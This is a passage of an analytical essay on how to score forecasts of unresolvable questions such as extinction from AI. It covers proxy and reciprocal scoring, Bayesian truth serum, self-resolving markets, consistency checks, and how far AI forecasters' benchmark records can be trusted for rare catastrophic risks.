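With a = 2, the value that worked best on earlier tournament data, an average of 70% becomes 84%. Small probabilities change much more proportionally, with 3% becoming about 0.1% and 0.38% becoming about 0.0015%. This adjustment would be right only if the forecasters had largely separate evidence. If they all had the same evidence, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. An organiser who used a = 2 for extinction questions could reward forecasts far below what almost anyone in the crowd believed.

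Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project. They took pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and checked how often proxy scores and outcome-based scores identified the better one. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores were right 73% of the time and outcome-based scores 82%, where chance would give 50%. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better, probably because they depend less on luck.

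Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, use the Brier score that a forecaster would expect to get if the crowd were right. One of them gave a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation before the end of 2022, and a crowd of experts gave 25%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected score is

0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.15² = 0.1975.

Among 175 people who made five rounds of forecasts, mostly about events in November 2020, these proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with actual accuracy. Proxy scores on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on another set almost as well as real scores did. Proxy scores were mainly useful for filtering out people who made large errors. Choosing forecasters by proxy score kept the crowd's accuracy about the same with far fewer people.

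The same approach works on language models. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored each model against an extremized combination of other models' forecasts. These proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores, predicted future performance almost as well as Brier scores did, and varied less over time.

Simple means and medians of the forecasts sometimes performed poorly, while averaging the log odds and then extremizing worked consistently. These methods can give very different proxies when some forecasts are small. For forecasts of 1% and 50%, the simple mean is 25.5%, but averaging the log odds gives 9.1% even before extremizing. For questions about extinction, nobody can use the outcome to check which proxy is better.

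### Rewarding unexpectedly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which can reward people for a minority opinion. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of people will choose each one. An answer then earns

ln(actual share/average predicted share),

using a geometric average. Respondents also lose points for predicting the shares badly. To ask about extinction, an organiser could offer ranges such as "below 1%" and "1% to 5%".

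Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 60% say yes, and they expect 80% of people to agree. The 40% who say no expect only 30% to agree with them, because they know the mistake is common. The average predicted share for "no" is about 24%. Since 40% chose it, "no" scores about 0.53 and "yes" scores about −0.23.

Respondents can expect to score higher by answering honestly because people usually treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, and so expect it to be more common than others predict. The proof assumes that there are many respondents and that they reason correctly from shared starting beliefs.

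The serum also rewards false beliefs if they are more common than people think. If 10% of the public believed a conspiracy theory and the average guess was that 3% did, the believers would score 1.2. Similarly, if more people worried about extinction from AI than respondents expected, those who said they were worried would score well whatever the real risk. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong.

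### Markets that settle themselves

In a *self-resolving prediction market*, participants forecast one after another, and each can see the earlier forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose ending the market at random and using the final forecast in place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was q₀, a participant changes it to q and the final forecast is r, that participant earns

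r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

For example, someone who moves the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the market ends at 25% and loses 0.077 if it ends at 5%. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

Participants might try to mislead the people after them to influence the final forecast. To prevent this, the organiser pays the last few participants a flat fee and scores only those far enough from the end that later participants' information outweighs their influence. If the organiser wants to score about 40 people and pay ten a flat fee, the market should have a 2% chance of ending after each forecast, so that it lasts for 50 forecasts on average.

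Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy under certain assumptions. Two of these assumptions fit AI risk poorly. One is that participants start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, whereas people bring very different starting beliefs to AI risk. The other is that participants' pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer, but many people read the same few papers. If the last ten participants all rely on one paper, they add much less information than ten independent sources would. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

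An organiser could also run an ordinary prediction market and settle it at the last price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes researchers who did this after the scientific replications they were betting on took longer than planned. The market had predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected it to settle on the real results. The paper argues that traders who knew only the final price counted would be trading in a bubble with no underlying value.

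### Looking for contradictions

An organiser can also check whether a person's forecasts fit together, which doesn't require a reference group. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten rules, including these:

| Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its not happening add up to 100% | 50% that a candidate wins, 60% that the candidate doesn't |
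| If one event implies another, it cannot be more likely | 2% for extinction by 2050, 1% for extinction by 2100 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 50% for A, 20% for B if A happens, 30% for both |

They measure the size of a contradiction by how much money a trader could be certain to make from it. If someone gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader could sell them a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. For an event given probability a and its opposite given probability b, their exact measure is

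−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

A forecaster fails the check at a score of 0.01, which is about the score for giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. This threshold is too lenient for rare events. Someone who gives a 0.38% chance of extinction and a 98% chance of no extinction has implied extinction risks of both 0.38% and 2%, which differ by a factor of about five, but scores only 0.006 and passes.

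Across the language models that Paleka and colleagues tested, more consistent models usually had better Brier scores. Consistency on the third rule in the table was one of the better predictors of accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The first rule was unreliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets. Some of the link exists because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on the targeted rules but not reliably more accurate.

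Very bad forecasts can also be consistent. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and one who gives every catastrophe a 0% chance of happening and a 100% chance of not happening can pass them all.

### Errors that the whole group shares

Reciprocal and proxy scores can identify people who are careless or have unusual views, but they cannot show that the reference group itself is wrong. The XPT superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It did so in July 2025. The table compares the penalties for three possible forecasts:

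| Forecast | Against superforecasters' median | Against experts' median | Against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 0.004 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The 50% forecast scores best against the outcome, even though it scores worst against either group. Combining the groups' forecasts would not have helped, because both were too low. Under reciprocal scoring, even someone who was sure AI would succeed would have scored best by predicting the low median. One event doesn't prove that 50% was the right probability, but both groups were also too low on other AI benchmarks.

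If the groups disagree, the organiser's choice of reference group largely determines which forecasts look good. On extinction by 2100, a forecast of 0.38% would score best if superforecasters were the reference group, and 3% would score best if experts were. Karger and colleagues discuss a variant for questions on which opinion divides into schools, in which forecasters predict what each school will say. Scoblic and others proposed it for forecasts about China. Applied to AI, it would show who understands both sides of the argument, but not which side is right.

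Defenders accept that these methods cannot fully replace outcomes. In their 2022 plan for the XPT, Karger and colleagues call outcomes the "gold standard" and predictions of other people's forecasts the "silver standard". They would trust the silver standard only where it reduces random variation or bias, or helps to predict events that do resolve. They propose asking both kinds of question together, so that researchers can keep checking whether people who predict the reference group well also predict outcomes well. Once a group has shown its accuracy, reciprocal scoring would extend its judgment to questions that nobody can score against outcomes.

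This is a good defence of using the methods to encourage effort. For a question about 2100, the usual alternative is no reward for accuracy, and reciprocal scoring clearly beat that in the 2021 experiment. It is a weaker defence of using them to certify the answer, because the reference group's accuracy has to carry over to the new question. The Covid forecasters had excellent records and still predicted only about a third as many deaths as occurred in the first nine months of 2021. An organiser could choose a reference group for its record on AI benchmarks instead of world politics, which would probably help with questions like the Olympiad one. But that record would not show that the group was right about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

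## What changes when the forecaster is an AI?

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster as usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, modified to forecast well. Even a busy human forecaster builds up a record of only a few hundred questions, too few to show reliably whether they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. An AI forecaster can answer that many in an afternoon because many copies can work at once. If these systems are as accurate as the best people, organisers could test them on far more questions about rare events than any person could attempt.

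### Level with the best people on ordinary questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, has 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

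In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time any model had done so. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

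People and AI systems compete in the Metaculus Cup by forecasting the same weekly batches of topical questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer season and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places when the season ended in September. No AI had won before. Winning a large contest takes luck as well as skill, so five places in the top ten are better evidence of skill than the win.

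The most careful comparison of AI and human forecasters is Metaculus's *FutureEval*, in which developers enter bots in seasonal tournaments and hand-picked "Pro Forecasters" answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten Pros. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's points per question |
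|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would occur by chance 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still ranked above every bot.

The teams could tie on average even if one of them exaggerated every rare risk tenfold, so a tie is little evidence of how well they forecast rare events. Metaculus bases these points on log scores, and on a yes-or-no question one point is a difference of 0.01 in the log score. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% loses about 0.67 points per question on average. If a tenth of the questions were about events that rare, the overall average would fall by only 0.07 points. By comparison, Metaculus's 95% confidence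 interval for the spring season ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

### Old human forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result in two pieces. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems answer different ones now. Developers have also learned where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the original tournaments found that they do better in teams.

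ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is meant to make scores on different questions comparable. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, against 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on its own questions, is −0.0220. Each adjusted score has a margin of error of about 0.017, much larger than the gap between them.

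The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, found that it does, because forecasters do better against the market when the price is near 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006, so different questions probably don't explain the tie on market questions. Good Judgment's points about teamwork and the age of the human forecasts are harder to answer. The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

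Some AI systems may be copying other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. According to the Institute's earlier analysis, which Good Judgment quotes, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with these prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due, and that none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as the price the entries had been shown, but that price was ten days older. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by copying the price ForecastBench had shown them, which is a less dramatic but still poor result. The Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard, because these systems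 have tools that the simpler models lack.

The two forecasters at the centre of the dispute perform best. Without the correction, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat even the newer price. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters could see the market price too.

Weaker systems forecast much better when they are given the market price. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nobody can supply an equally useful price for extinction from AI, because no trader could collect on a bet that it will happen, so skill at improving on a good market price would be of little use for that question.

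### Thousands of rare events

AI forecasters make it much cheaper to collect forecasts of rare events. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that their most accurate single-model agent took five to six minutes and cost $0.55 per question. The table applies that price to the question counts calculated earlier and compares the results with those for a person who spends 20 minutes on each question.

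| What the test has to detect | Independent questions | Cost with AI | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% | 445 | $245 | 148 hours |
| A forecaster who says 0.02% when the truth is 0.0001% | 15,500 | $8,500 | 5,200 hours |
| A forecaster who rounds every smaller risk up to 1%, on questions of all kinds | 100,000 | $55,000 | 33,000 hours |

The last test would take one person about 16 years of full-time work, but it would be a small expense for an AI company. The organiser still has to find the questions, which must be about rare events. Liptay and colleagues' set of 1,417 ordinary questions can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, which is about 50 times the expected penalty for saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%.

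Incorrectly recorded outcomes could also ruin such a test. With so many questions, an organiser would probably use AI to look up the outcomes, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one such system. Suppose 10,000 events each have a 0.1% chance, and the system gets 1% of outcomes wrong in either direction. About ten events will happen, but the system will record about 110. A forecaster who says 1% for each event will then score better than one who correctly says 0.1%. People could fix most of these errors by checking every recorded "yes", which is manageable.

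Dividing one event into many questions adds less evidence than it seems to. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who says 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated because one of the five favourites won, a rate of 20% rather than 10%. The informed forecaster does get the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), but all 100 answers depend on a single election.

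### Testing on past dates

An organiser can test a model on past events instead of waiting for new ones. In a *backtest*, the model is supposed to use only the information available on some past date to forecast what happened next, but later information can leak in.

Sometimes a model can infer the answer to a test question from the fact that the answer is already known. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A model given this question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is "no", because a "yes" couldn't be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another needed little or no forecasting for reasons of this kind.

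For rare disasters, the problem could be much worse. Suppose an organiser collects 1,000 old questions about whether different disasters will happen by 2040. Ten of those disasters have already happened, and the other 990 questions are still open. If the test includes only resolved questions, all ten answers will be "yes", and a model that always says 100% will get a perfect score. Writing questions from old news articles has a similar effect, because journalists mostly report things that happened. For example, one question in such a set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street.

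Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the search to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the pandemic. A model that saw those results in a test of pandemic forecasting would have a strong hint.

Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch avoid this by letting models search only a frozen store of about 10,100 web pages per question. Their questions date from October 2025 and resolved by December. But a frozen store can't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has training data that run to January 2026, and its forecasts seemed to draw on information that nobody had in October 2025. This problem is especially serious for famous disasters, because so many people write about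 them afterwards.

The safest backtest uses only events from after a model's training data end, which may span only a few months for a new model. Events in the same few months tend to share causes, such as a war or a market crash, so thousands of questions about them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The range of subjects is also limited. In one count of ForecastBench's questions, 3,220 of 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflict. Testing over several separate periods would help, but a new model's training data already cover the earlier ones.

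Waiting for new events avoids hindsight, but companies replace models faster than long questions resolve. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far are short-term. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, switching from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the Brier score on the same questions from 0.138 to 0.129. A ten-year record would belong to a model that almost nobody still used. Its successors would probably be more accurate on ordinary questions, but not necessarily about the distant future.

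### How accuracy changes on harder questions

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers now need to find out how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less traditional kinds of question, such as conditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The Institute was preparing a better test.

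Policymakers usually want to know what effect a policy would have, which is even harder to forecast. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster about every combination of the relevant circumstances, then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI. To check the answers, the Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe both the true probabilities and the effect of the decision.

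Forecasting AI progress is another weak point. Alexander says that in early summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

The most detailed measurements concern distant forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 30 language models the early part of various time series and asked for a range of possible later values. They scored the answers with the CRPS, which assesses the whole range, and calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability and their accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to forecast better.

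| Series | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, population and other measures in *Freeciv* games | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Measles cases in US states, 1928–1962 | +0.64 | −0.41 |

The more capable models did worse at long horizons. Both negative figures have wide confidence intervals that only just exclude zero, but the pattern was stronger in simulated epidemics where cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down, with a correlation of −0.62. When the series grew linearly before falling, the correlation was +0.61. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the problem arises when growth accelerates and then stops. More capable models detect the growth and extend it further, so the top of their forecast range is far too high.

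Historical context didn't always help. Telling the models which country's Covid figures they were looking at reversed the pattern, but telling them about episodes of hyperinflation made no difference. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

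A yes-or-no track record would not have shown any of this. On the *Freeciv* games, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse ranges (a correlation of +0.45). An organiser who chose a model by its Brier score could therefore get a worse forecast of how large a loss might be, which is the mistake Taleb warned about with human forecasters. The models mostly saw bare numbers and had little chance to reason, though the effect was stronger in a group of models that reasoned at length about the *Freeciv* questions. Newer models may also behave differently.

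Both human and AI forecasters have so far mostly expected too little AI progress, so we can't simply conclude that AI forecasts about AI are too high. Growth in AI abilities could still stop, as it does in an epidemic.

There is less evidence on improbable events. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Dominus found that the average forecaster's Brier score, relative to the market's, was about 0.035 worse on these questions than on questions near 50%. For the 90 strongest entries, the difference was 0.013. Accuracy relative to the market therefore seems to fall as events become less likely, and most of the AI outcomes in dispute are much less likely than 5%.

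Liptay and colleagues also had expert forecasters examine 130 of an AI agent's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. In one common error, the agent explained why the most extreme version of an event was unlikely, then gave too low a probability to a milder version. An agent that did this with AI risk might dismiss an extinction scenario and then underestimate the probability of an accident that kills a million people.

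### AI forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. The table compares their September 2026 figures for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity with answers to similar questions from people:

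| By the end of | Four AI models, 2026 | Experts on the Institute's panel, 2026 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |

The AI models' figures are close to those of the XPT's AI experts, but this may not be independent support. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web before it answers, and the XPT's results are public. Those results could have appeared in the models' searches or training data. The models' figures also differ from one another, with Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

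The Institute says that AI systems' record on ForecastBench gives some basis for trusting forecasts like these. The dashboard runs weekly and covers many dates and levels of harm, so it will produce far more forecasts than the XPT did, but this won't create more outcomes to score them against. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that will favour the panel's 0.3% over the AI models' 0.47% by a factor of only 1.002.

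A large, excellent record on other subjects could still hide a serious error about AI. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% chance to each of a million independent events, mostly bankruptcies, storms and coups, and about 1,000 happen, as expected. Suppose also that 100 of the questions concern a new kind of AI accident whose true chance is 3%, which is 30 times the model's forecast. This raises the expected number of events only from 1,000 to about 1,003, while luck alone could easily move the total by 60 in either direction.

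An examiner could find the error by scoring those 100 questions separately, because about three of the accidents would happen instead of none. That works for accidents that can happen many times, but the first loss of control over a superintelligent AI would have no earlier cases to score. Researchers could replay a *Freeciv* game thousands of times and count how often an empire collapses, but the game's programmers have already decided what can destroy one.
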